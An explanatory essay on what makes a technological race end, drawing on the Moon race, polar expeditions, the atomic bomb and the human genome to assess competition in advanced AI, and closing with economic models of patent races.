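# Races with a finish line and open-ended competition in advanced AI

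## How the race to the Moon got a finish line, and what happened after it was crossed

A technological race is a contest in which rival states or companies try to reach some capability first. A race has a finish line if the rivals state a goal in advance and accept it, outsiders can check whether it has been reached, and reaching it leaves no reason to go on competing. Other rivalries are open-ended. No achievement settles them, and whoever leads can extend the lead or lose it. The contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to put people on the Moon is the standard example of a race with a finish line. Politicians and executives also call the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a race, and often compare it to the Moon race, although the competitors have not agreed on an end point. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what happened in the 1960s,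 and some of the dates in the popular version of that history are wrong.

### Looking for a contest the United States could win

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957 and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. Before Gagarin's flight, most Americans who considered a Moon landing thought it too expensive, according to *International Politics*, a document collection from the Digital Public Library of America. President John F. Kennedy also thought the estimated cost of more than $20 billion was too high and put off a decision, according to the NASA history *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. A week later, as an American-backed invasion of Cuba was failing at the Bay of Pigs, he called in Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who headed the government's space council, to discuss how to catch up.

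The written instructions followed on 20 April. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon, or a rocket that would take a man there and bring him back. He asked whether any other programme promised “dramatic results in which we could win”. He also asked about the cost and whether people were working on the existing programmes 24 hours a day, but not what anyone would do on the Moon.

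Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, reviewed the candidates within two days. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, he saw no chance of being first with an orbiting laboratory, because Soviet flights had already demonstrated the capability. The Soviets could also land instruments gently on the Moon whenever they chose. But a crewed landing needed a large new booster, a new spacecraft and a good deal of other technology, and Dryden doubted that the Soviets had much of a head start on any of it. He gave 1967 as a possible date for a first attempt.

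NASA's plans from the Eisenhower years already had Americans landing on the Moon between 1970 and 1975. Dryden gave NASA's latest estimate for that ten-year programme as $22.3 billion. Aiming for 1967 raised the figure to $33.7 billion, and he attributed the increase, about a third of the new total, largely to paying for the work in a shorter time.

The clearest reasoning came from Wernher von Braun, the engineer who directed NASA's rocket centre in Alabama. In a letter of 29 April, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he inferred from a recent Soviet launch to Venus that the rocket used could lift 14,000 pounds into orbit. The American one-man Mercury capsule weighed 3,900 pounds. With that rocket, he wrote, the Soviets could orbit a small laboratory that year, which the United States could not do before 1964. They could also send one man around the Moon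 in 1962 or 1963 if they did without the emergency escape provisions that NASA required. But landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home required a rocket about ten times as powerful, which the United States did not have and the Soviet Union probably did not have either.

The task was attractive because it was difficult. The Soviets would have been first to reach a goal just beyond their existing rocket, but a goal that required ten times its performance put both countries near the same starting point, and the larger American economy would then be an advantage. Von Braun rated the chance of winning as “excellent” and thought an all-out programme could land a crew in 1967 or 1968. He also advised choosing very few goals and giving everything else low priority.

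Johnson had reported to Kennedy a day earlier. *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961) argued that other countries would align themselves with whichever power they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. On 3 May Johnson brought senators and officials together to build support. James Webb, NASA's administrator, was nervous about the programme's scale and asked for a lasting commitment, saying it would be a national disgrace to start a big programme and then have to stop for lack of money. Johnson replied that Congress could only vote funds a year at a time, as it did for a big dam.

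Webb and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, settled the recommendation over the following weekend. In their report of 8 May, *Recommendations for Our National Space Program* (1961), they listed four reasons for going into space: science, commercial or civilian use, military use and national prestige. They judged that the United States was behind only in prestige. They acknowledged that a feat such as orbiting a man could bring prestige even if it had marginal scientific, commercial or military value, and they recommended landing people on the Moon because "man, not merely machines" caught the world's imagination.

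Webb and McNamara also had a reason to go that did not depend on winning. They conceded that the Soviets might arrive first, but thought it better to come second than not to go at all, since the United States would have mastered the technology either way. Johnson had written much the same. The prospect of victory explains why they preferred a landing to an orbiting laboratory or a flight around the Moon, but only partly explains why they wanted to spend the money.

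On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. According to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum (2020), he chose the goal to focus and mobilize a lagging space effort. NASA then had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight and had not decided whether to launch one large spacecraft or assemble it from parts in Earth orbit, according to a historian writing in Communications of the ACM. Because the date and the task stayed fixed, managers worked backwards from them to the day when each of thousands of subsystems had to be ready.

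The deadline made the program less safe. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months. The mission controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards that they had been “too gung-ho about the schedule”. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the decade ended.

### Demobilization began before the landing

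The budget figures only partly fit the usual account, in which the United States won the race to the Moon and then lost interest. In the version given in Communications of the ACM, nobody saw a need to pay for Moon bases or a crewed flight to Mars once the Soviets were beaten, and Apollo ended like a television show that had lost its audience. In the table below, the shares of federal spending come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and the dollar amounts come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The dollar amounts are budget authority, which is permission to spend, so they tend to change a little before spending does.

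| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending | NASA's budget authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% | $1,825 million |
| 1963 | 2.3% | $3,673 million |
| 1964 | 3.5% | $5,100 million |
| 1965 | 4.3% | $5,250 million |
| 1966 | 4.4% | $5,175 million |
| 1967 | 3.4% | $4,966 million |
| 1968 | 2.7% | $4,587 million |
| 1969 | 2.3% | $3,991 million |
| 1970 | 1.9% | $3,746 million |

NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen to about half that level by fiscal 1969, which ended on 30 June, three weeks before the Moon landing. It kept falling, to 1.0% in 1975, but about 60% of the drop between 1966 and 1975 came before the landing.

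Employment followed the same course. NASA's contractors employed 36,500 people on its work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, and the agency's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Another NASA volume, *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, puts peak employment at 433,000, with 390,000 of them in industry, and reports that 190,000 of those jobs were gone by 1969.

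Webb, who in 1961 had feared the disgrace of starting and then stopping, in effect closed the Moon rocket's production line a year before the first landing. NASA had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets, the only American launchers able to carry a crew to the Moon, and held an option on a second batch. On 1 August 1968, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, Webb refused to pay for the parts that had to be ordered well in advance for a sixteenth rocket. No Apollo crew had yet flown.

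Spending fell early partly because a big engineering project costs most while people are designing the hardware and building the factories, test stands and launch pads, and most of that work on Apollo was done by the late 1960s. The order in which people left is consistent with this. The work at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida came last, and *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, reports that the number of people employed there on Apollo launches didn't peak until 1968, at 17,000, and then fell by half by the middle of 1970.

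NASA also had to compete for money. Military spending rose from 41.3% of the federal total in 1965 to 45.1% in 1968, as the war in Vietnam grew, and the share going to health and human services doubled between 1966 and 1969. NASA's share would have shrunk even if its budget had stayed level. Without adjusting for inflation, its budget authority fell by 24% from 1965 to 1969, which was a serious cut but much smaller than the halving of its share suggests.

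Neither point explains why nothing took Apollo's place. An agency with another large goal would have moved its engineers to it, and NASA had candidates: an orbiting laboratory, an unmanned mission to Mars and a nuclear rocket engine. The first cuts fell mainly on those programmes, according to *Moonport*. Apollo's own development money shrank too, from $2.9 billion in fiscal 1967 to $2 billion in fiscal 1969, but Congress kept funding the landing while it cut the programmes meant to come after it. The finish line seems to have shaped budgets well before anyone reached it. Once the hardware for reaching the Moon was mostly paid for, the argument that had justified the expense applied to nothing else on NASA's list.

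The cancellations after the first landing are better evidence for the usual story than the overall budget is, because by then the hardware existed. NASA had planned ten landings. In January 1970 its new administrator, Thomas Paine, cancelled Apollo 20 so that its rocket could launch the Skylab space station instead. In September he dropped two more flights, against the advice of two scientific review boards, and renumbered the rest so that the series would end with Apollo 17, which flew in December 1972. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions, scientists were enraged that cancelling the two flights saved so little. The chemist Harold Urey put the saving at about $40 million in operating costs, on a programme that had already cost $25 billion. The astronomer Thomas Gold compared the decision to buying a Rolls-Royce and then claiming not to be able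 to afford the petrol. Two of the unused rockets ended up on public display.

A government that valued Moon landings for their science would hardly have stopped there. The *New York Times*, which had long opposed Apollo's high priority, wrote at the time that the decision could only vindicate those who said prestige had been the motive all along.

By then, President Richard Nixon had set out the new policy in *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* (Nixon, 1970). He complained that on taking office he had found no clear, comprehensive plans for what should follow the first landing. His proposals included unmanned missions to all the planets and, eventually, sending people to Mars, but he set no deadline for a crewed Mars landing and asked for a smaller budget than the year before. He wrote that space should be a continuing activity, without separate leaps on a “crash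 timetable”, and that it would have to compete for money with other government programs. Logsdon (2018), in *Lessons from the Past*, identifies this as the point at which space went from a national priority to one of many normal government activities.

NASA kept flying crews and probes after the United States gave up the race. Its share of federal spending fell until 1975 and then stayed between 0.7% and 1.0% for the next two decades, somewhat below its 1962 level.

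### The Soviet side

Webb and McNamara had told Kennedy that the Soviets had announced a lunar landing as a major objective. Soviet officials had talked about the Moon, but the leadership did not order a crewed landing until August 1964, when Apollo had been under way for three years. Its secret decree set 1967–68 as the target. The Soviet plan depended on the N1, a rocket of about the Saturn V's size with 30 engines in its first stage. Engineers never fired all 30 together on the ground before trying to fly the rocket. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. The second failure, on 3 July 1969, wrecked the launch pad less than three weeks before Armstrong and Aldrin landed.

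From late 1969 Soviet leaders presented orbiting stations as the main route into space and denied having raced for the Moon at all. They launched the first station, Salyut 1, in April 1971. Because the government had kept its Moon landing programme secret, it could easily change goals without admitting defeat, and it acknowledged the programme only in 1989. Engineers nevertheless kept working on the N1 Moon rocket until 1974, five years after the Soviet Union had lost the race.

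The Moon landing ended one contest within a larger rivalry that had no finish line. Webb and McNamara noted that nearly all the early Soviet spacecraft had been launched on a single type of intercontinental missile. Both countries built such missiles, and warheads for them, before, during and after Apollo. In 1966, when NASA's share of federal spending peaked, the American military's share was nearly ten times as large. In 1969 it was 19 times as large.

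### The competitors in advanced AI

In AI, companies do most of the competing, with governments behind them. They build models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data until they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American developers: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Their models are close enough in ability that a new release from one developer can overtake the others.

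China's best-known developers include DeepSeek and the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese firms lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the best of these are some months behind the strongest American systems. This comparison covers only released models. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true order and the size of the gaps are hard for outsiders to establish. The Moon race also had some of this uncertainty, mostly on the Soviet side.

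Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some developers say they are trying to build one or the other, and commentators often treat AGI as the point at which someone wins the AI race.

The US government itself compares competition in AI to the space race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the AI Race*. Max Scott, a former American diplomat who has also worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the analogy is misleading. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that entering orbit or landing on the Moon gave the public a clear result and a sense of closure, whereas AI advances continuously and may become AGI without an identifiable moment of arrival.

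Scott is largely right about the landing, but reaching orbit was a milestone, an achievement that anyone could check and after which the competition continued. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and then the first man into orbit, and both times the United States responded by spending more. The landing became a finish line partly because Kennedy had named it eight years earlier as the goal to reach first, and partly because neither government chose to name another goal afterward.

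## What makes a goal a finish line

Rivals in a technological race can call almost any achievement the goal, but it works as a finish line only if someone stated it in advance, outsiders can check it, the rivals accept it, and reaching it ends the contest.

Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden and Joseph Priestley in England both isolated oxygen in the early 1770s. Other chemists could repeat the experiments and agreed that the discovery mattered, and nobody could discover oxygen again. But no one had stated the goal beforehand, so neither man could hurry to reach it. A competitor can also abuse unstated goals by announcing them only after reaching them, so that it never has to lose in public. In *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (Reason, 1979), the American space engineer James Oberg described the early Soviet firsts as a series of surprise “space spectaculars”.

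The race to the North Pole had every feature of a finish line except a reliable way to check the result. Explorers had named the goal long before, everyone in the field accepted it, and only one party could be first. In September 1909 two Americans, Frederick Cook and Robert Peary, each announced that he had reached the pole, Cook in April 1908 and Peary in April 1909. Neither brought back evidence that could settle the matter, and historians now doubt both claims. Even so, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who had been preparing a northern expedition, decided after hearing the news to head for the South Pole instead.

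Acceptance by the other side is easy to overlook because one side can supply everything else alone. Some Americans thought their government had set up a race to the Moon that the Soviet Union had not accepted. *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing?* (Little, 2019) recounts that Senator J. William Fulbright said in 1963 that the country was probably racing itself, and that a *New York Times* editorial in 1964 called Apollo a “one-nation race”. If they had been right, Apollo would have been a very expensive engineering project with a deadline, and nobody would have lost when it succeeded.

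In 1929 the builders of the Chrysler Building and 40 Wall Street in New York competed openly to build the tallest building in the world. Both sides wanted the same title, and anyone could compare the heights. The Chrysler Building won the title and held it for 11 months, until the Empire State Building opened. A record like this is a milestone that shows who was ahead on a certain day and gives everyone else a number to beat.

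### How much it matters who comes first

A finish line determines when a contest ends. The prize gap is the difference between what the first to finish gets and what the others get. A contest can have a finish line without a prize gap, or the reverse. It can also have several prize gaps of different sizes. In Webb and McNamara's argument for Apollo, the gap was large in prestige but small in technology, which the country would master either way.

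Competition in AI could have a large prize gap at any given moment and still never end. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the gap is small because knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage depends on factories, capital and manufacturing skill. Their argument is therefore stronger for algorithms than for the chips that run them.

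Rivals could also agree to shrink the gap between them. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the United States and China would probably both be better off if they simultaneously obtained transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to guarantee military and economic dominance. The goal would be the same, but neither country would gain anything by reaching it first.

### The Moon landing

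Kennedy stated the goal of a Moon landing eight years before it happened, and nobody with any standing disputed the result. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, acknowledged the American success in a speech three months after the landing. It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union had ever accepted the goal.

According to The Space Review, the CIA told Kennedy and his advisers that it did not know whether the Soviet Union was heading for the Moon. Kennedy still chose the Moon as the goal for both countries, based on what the Soviet Union had done in Earth orbit.

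In October 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told foreign journalists that his country had no "present plans" for a lunar landing, though its scientists were studying the problem. American news agencies reported that he had withdrawn from the race. CIA analysts wrote in *Khrushchev's Press Conference on 25 October 1963* (1963) that his words hardly justified that reading, but the reports still hurt Apollo politically. The Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, said that Khrushchev had given Apollo's opponents new ammunition, and the programme's supporters in Congress were worried, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen*. Apollo's supporters needed a rival, and a few remarks from Khrushchev could deprive them of one.

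At that point he may have been telling the truth, but the Soviet leadership later adopted the American goal in secret. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) uses declassified files to reconstruct the change. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, made the Moon his top priority for the N1 rocket only in July 1963, under the influence of Apollo. Khrushchev approved a landing at a Kremlin meeting on 17 July 1964, about two weeks before the secret decree. Siddiqi thinks Kennedy's well-publicized deadline clearly influenced the Soviet target date.

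Soviet secrecy about the Moon race was incomplete. In 1966 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov said that the Soviet Union would not be beaten to the Moon, and joked that it would get there a year before the Americans, whatever date they managed. Reason collected similar remarks by other cosmonauts. But no Soviet leader publicly committed the state to a date, as Kennedy had. Accepting the goal in private was enough to make the Soviet Union spend money and take risks to compete, but it did not bind the country to the result.

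The Apollo 11 landing ended the lunar contest, although the Soviet programme was slow to react. NASA's history *Challenge to Apollo* puts the peak of funding for the Soviet landing programme at about $1.8 billion in 1970, the year after the landing. In July of that year Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, was still scheduling two crewed landings for 1973. Oberg told Little that the Soviets carried on because the Americans might have a setback or get tired and stop, leaving them room to do better. By 1974 Mishin's engineers had two improved rockets ready to test, but they had lost political support. Oberg wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990) that repeating Apollo so many years later would bring no glory, and that an attempt would have confirmed that an inferior programme had existed all along. The wider rivalry in missiles and influence continued.

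### The atomic bomb

Some physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The goal was definite, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. But both governments worked in secret, so neither could see how far the other had got. In 1942 German army officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German programme shrank to research on a reactor. The Americans, who were just starting to build on a huge scale, didn't know this and spent more than two years racing a competitor that had effectively dropped out.

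Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. If beating Germany to the bomb had been the project's only purpose, the project could have stopped. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, and the first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

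The American bomb then gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to catch up. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, and the two countries went on to compete over the number and yield of their weapons and over missiles. The first working bomb was a milestone in this longer rivalry, though it had looked like a finish line to people thinking about one war and one enemy.

The prize gap also changed. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference during the Cold War. The size of the prize depended on whether the rivals were already fighting for survival,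 so nobody could have judged it from the weapon alone.

### The human genome

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. In 1998 a company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would finish in three years, and the public project brought its own dates forward. Both sides accepted the same stated goal. They also competed directly for money, since Celera planned to sell access to its data while the public laboratories were posting theirs online within a day.

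On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton stood at the White House between the leaders of the two efforts to sequence the human genome and announced what amounted to a tie. Both efforts had only a draft, and the public version had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the public project announced that it had completed the sequence, though fewer than 400 gaps remained and about 8% of the genome was still unread, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not put in order. A different group published a gapless sequence of everything except the Y chromosome in 2022, and the Y chromosome followed a year later.

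Any of these dates could count as the end, because a genome can be sequenced more or less completely. If the rivals had insisted on the whole sequence, neither would have won in 2000 or for two decades afterwards. Instead they agreed on a line that both had already crossed, which avoided a quarrel over who was first and let Celera turn to developing drugs. A goal that can be met by degrees can therefore still end a race if the competitors agree on how much counts as finishing. One side could just as easily have declared victory on a draft while the other refused to recognize anything short of the whole sequence.

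### The South Pole

The race to the South Pole in 1911 comes closest to meeting every requirement. Robert Falcon Scott had publicly made the Pole the main aim of his British expedition. Amundsen hid his plan until he was at sea in 1910, then telegraphed Scott that he was heading south, so both men knew about the contest a year before either set out across the ice. Some people in Norway and Britain thought Amundsen had broken etiquette. In his diary, which Mystic Seaport summarizes, he asked whether the quest for the Pole belonged only to Scott, and called the complainers idiots.

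The dispute over the North Pole was two years old, and Amundsen took care to prove that he had reached the South Pole. He and four companions arrived at three in the afternoon of 14 December, a time given in a headline above *Capt. Amundsen's Full Story of His Dash to the South Pole* (Amundsen, 1912). According to Bokselskap, a Norwegian online library, they spent four days there taking observations and circling the spot to be sure they had enclosed it, set out flags in four directions, and left a tent. Amundsen wrote that they were definitely the first only on 17December, when the observations had been confirmed. Scott's party reached the tent about a month later and took a letter that Amundsen had left in it for the King of Norway. All five men died on the way back, and the searchers who found their bodies also found the letter, which was evidence that Amundsen had got there first.

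Nobody stood at the Pole again for 44 years, until an American aircraft landed there in 1956. Coming second had been worth so little that no one thought coming third would justify the trip. Explorers still had the ambition that had driven the race, but they wanted a new goal because the old one had been permanently achieved. Ernest Shackleton, who had turned back 97 miles short of the Pole in 1909, wrote in the preface to *South* (republished by Standard Ebooks) that after Amundsen one great object remained in the Antarctic, to cross the continent from sea to sea. In a prospectus for potential backers, quoted in the American Museum of Natural History's *The Shackleton Expedition*, he described the crossing as the last great polar journey that could be made. He set off to attempt it in 1914.

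### Different races at the same time

American policy treats AI as a contest with “a single finish line and a single victor”, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow and technology executive who spent much of his career in China, distinguishes four kinds of competition that the word “race” covers. In a simple race, competitors try to be first to a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other. An innovation race has many rounds and can have many winners, as in robotics or clean energy. In a platform race, which Graylin calls an infinite game, companies compete to have the most developers and customers build on their systems.

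Graylin gives the simple race a clear finish line, but notes that the lead on benchmarks changes hands every month and confers no lasting advantage, so a benchmark is a milestone by the definitions used here. The arms race doesn't fit neatly either, since the wartime race for the bomb was secretive and still had a definite goal. Graylin's categories mostly describe how competitors behave and divide the gains, so they are more useful for judging the prize gap than for identifying a finish line. An innovation race has a small gap because several competitors can profit at once. A platform race could have a large one if users found it hard to switch, though Arbel and Tokson see few signs of that in AI so far.

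The typology is most useful on the question of acceptance, because it allows two rivals to be in different contests while each watches the other. Graylin believes that the United States is investing in the simple race and the arms race, and that China increasingly competes in the other two, by spreading adequate and cheap AI through its industries and giving models away to developers abroad. “You're only running a race, if you're trying to get to the same endpoint,” he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. His best evidence is China's response to the H200, an American AI chip that he thinks performs about twice as well as Huawei's. When Washington allowed its sale to China, Beijing held back purchases to protect its own chipmakers. He argues that a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought it.

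That inference is reasonable but uncertain. A government that expected a long contest and another supply cutoff by Washington might refuse the chips and still want AGI. Graylin himself acknowledges that one or two Chinese laboratories share the American goal. The Soviet case also shows the risk of inferring a rival's aims from what its leaders say and do in public. For most of the 1960s, the evidence seemed to favor observers who wrongly thought Moscow wasn't racing.

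Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy, to shape the global market for the technology, and a race to the bottom. They divide the competition by field of activity, whereas Graylin divides it by type of game. It is hard to imagine a country ever finishing the work of bringing AI into its economy, so 
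this longer list of races does not add any finish lines.

### Changing the contest after losing it

A competitor that never publicly accepted the goal can say afterwards that it was aiming at something else. For example, five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower said that the American satellite programme had never been conducted as a race.

The Soviet switch to orbital stations in October 1969 was more elaborate and not well coordinated. Two days after Brezhnev announced it, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, told Swedish reporters that the country no longer had any scheduled plans for crewed flights to the Moon, which implied that it once had. At about the same time, another academician, Leonid Sedov, told reporters in Peru that the Soviet Union had never announced it would send men to the Moon.

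Von Braun had wanted a distant goal, but Dmitry Ustinov, the party official in charge of the Soviet space programme, needed one he could reach quickly. According to NASA's history, neither the Moon rocket nor a Mars expedition would have been ready in time. Ustinov also knew the Americans planned to launch their own space station, Skylab, in 1972, and he didn't want to lose again. The Soviet station, Salyut 1, went up first, which gave the Soviet Union a win in a contest it had chosen after losing an earlier one.

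Many people in the West accepted the new account, including the broadcaster Walter Cronkite, who told his American audience on the fifth anniversary of Apollo 11 that the Russians had never been in the race. Oberg argued in *Reason* that the story was accepted because it suited both the left, which had always thought Apollo a waste, and the right, which had always thought Soviet engineers incapable of it. The Soviet foreign ministry nearly revealed the truth in 1981, when it assured Australia that a falling satellite carried no nuclear material because it was an "experimental lunar cabin". According to Lindroos in *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program*, the official admission appeared in the newspaper *Izvestiya* in 1989.

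Scott's admirers could praise his courage and the rock samples his party had dragged back towards the coast, but nobody could claim that he hadn't been trying for the Pole. A government that came second in AI would find it much easier to deny that it had been pursuing the same goal as the winner. If an American company announced AGI, Beijing could point to the factories, hospitals and foreign customers using Chinese models and say that this kind of adoption had been its aim from the start. Unlike Brezhnev, it could cite years of published plans as evidence.

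## How rivals behave when the first across the line takes the prize

Patent law creates a finish line. The first inventor gets the exclusive right to an invention for some years, and a second inventor usually gets nothing. In the late 1970s, economists began to model how much firms spend on research when only the first to succeed is rewarded. Other researchers have since built similar models of AI development, in which competitors can save time by neglecting safety. Political scientists have separately studied why a state that expects to fall behind might attack its rival.

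### Patent races in which nobody leads

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which several identical firms each pay for research once, at the start. A firm's spending determines its success rate, h. Its probability of making the discovery by year t is 1 − e^(−ht), so a rate of 0.7 gives it about an even chance within the first year. The first firm to succeed wins a prize V, and the others lose what they paid. If the success rates of a firm's rivals add up to a, its chance of eventually winning is h/(a + h), which is its share of the combined success rate.

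When another firm joins Loury's race, the others spend less, because each now has a smaller chance of winning and pays the same whether it wins or loses. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because the newcomer adds more effort than the others withdraw. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it counts its improved chance of winning as a gain even though part of that improvement comes from lowering its rivals' chances.

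In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that each firm pays an amount x every year until one of them succeeds. If we ignore any fixed starting cost, a firm's expected profit is then (Vh − x)/(a + h + r), where r is the rate at which it discounts future money. This change reverses the effect of competition, and each firm now spends more when it has more rivals. Being in the race is worth something to a firm that has not yet won. Extra rivals reduce that value, so the firm has more to gain by winning now.

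AI developers have both kinds of cost. They can stop paying for electricity and staff if the race ends, but they can't recover what they have spent on a data centre. The two models therefore leave it unclear whether a new competitor would make the existing ones try harder.

### What the loser gets

A worked example shows how much the prize gap matters. Two racers compete for a prize of 100, with a discount rate of 0.1. Each chooses a success rate h, which costs 50h² a year to keep up, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The loser receives S. If the rival's rate is a, a racer's expected payoff is

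(100h + Sa − 50h²)/(a + h + 0.1)

This is Lee and Wilde's formula with a payment to the loser added. A racer raises its speed, h, until the cost of slightly more speed equals the benefit. The cost is 100h per unit of added speed. The benefit is the prize of 100 minus the expected payoff from staying in the race, which the racer gives up by ending it. At the best speed, therefore, the expected payoff equals 100 − 100h.

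Because the racers are identical, they choose the same rate in equilibrium, the point at which neither can do better by changing its own rate alone. Putting a = h into the first formula and setting the two expressions for the payoff equal gives

100 − 100h = (100h + Sh − 50h²)/(2h + 0.1)

which simplifies to

150h² − (90 − S)h − 10 = 0

| Loser receives (S) | Success rate of each racer (h) | Yearly spending by each | Average wait for the discovery | Expected payoff of each |
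|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.7 years | 30 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 9 | 1.2 years | 58 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 2.6 | 2.2 years | 77 |

The finish line is the same in every row. Racers who get nothing for losing go three times as fast as racers who get 100 either way, and spend about nine times as much. The racers in the last row still do some research because they would like the money soon, but each is content to let the other pay for it. A racer with no rival would choose a rate of 0.36, which is faster than each racer goes when the loser gets as much as the winner.

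Raising S also adds money to the example, but the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs matters more than the total. If the winner gets 50 and the loser nothing, the rate is 0.36. Doubling the winner's prize to 100 while keeping the gap at 50 raises the rate only to 0.42, but then widening the gap to 100 raises it to 0.70. If racers did not discount the future at all, the rate would be exactly the gap divided by 150, regardless of the size of the prize.

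The example also illustrates Loury's point about excessive effort. When the loser gets nothing, each racer expects a payoff of 30. If both held their rates down to 0.27, each would expect about 36. But if one kept to 0.27, the other could raise its expected payoff to 43 by speeding up to 0.57.

### Leaders and laggards

Firms in these first models cannot pull ahead, because after five years of unsuccessful research a firm is exactly where it started. Gilbert calls this property "memory-less" in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race. In their own first model, a firm's success rate grows with its experience. They assumed that one firm working alone could expect a profit, but that two firms would both expect a loss if they kept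 going until one made the discovery.

Under those conditions, a firm that starts even slightly earlier will be the only one to do research. If both firms did research, the earlier one would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing against a rival worthwhile. It would not quit after that point, so the other firm would have to quit or lose money. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the later one never starts, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

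This result depends on the follower being unable to take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues showed two ways a follower could do so. If research has stages, a lucky firm can finish the first stage before a more experienced rival, which then drops out. A follower can also catch up before the leader can respond if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay.

In one model, each firm needs a certain number of steps to finish and sees its rival's choices only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost. Firms that are level near the finish both take two steps. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period.

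The outcome is less predictable when the follower is only one step behind. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The follower can tie, which is worth 50 on average, only if it takes two steps while the leader takes one. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would give up, and then the leader would have no reason to take the second step. In equilibrium both choose at random. The leader takes two steps 76% of the time and the follower gives up 86% of the time. The follower gains nothing on average by competing, but its presence reduces the leader's expected profit from 95 to 88.

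A larger prize makes level firms compete hard over more of the race, but it does not bring a firm that is two steps behind back into contention. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) similarly found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, in which the leading boat doesn't need more sail as long as it can keep the others from passing.

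Effort changes less abruptly when luck plays a part throughout the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same conclusions for a race with two stages. In these models a lead tends to grow because the leader invests more.

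A firm that falls behind does not always give up. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's success rate depends on its current spending and on all its past research. The leader can then spend less and rely on what it already knows, while the follower may spend more to catch up. Doraszelski also found cases in which firms did not compete hardest when they were level. Whether a laggard gives up therefore depends heavily on how much past work contributes to the next discovery, and on whether the leader has to keep spending to benefit from that work.

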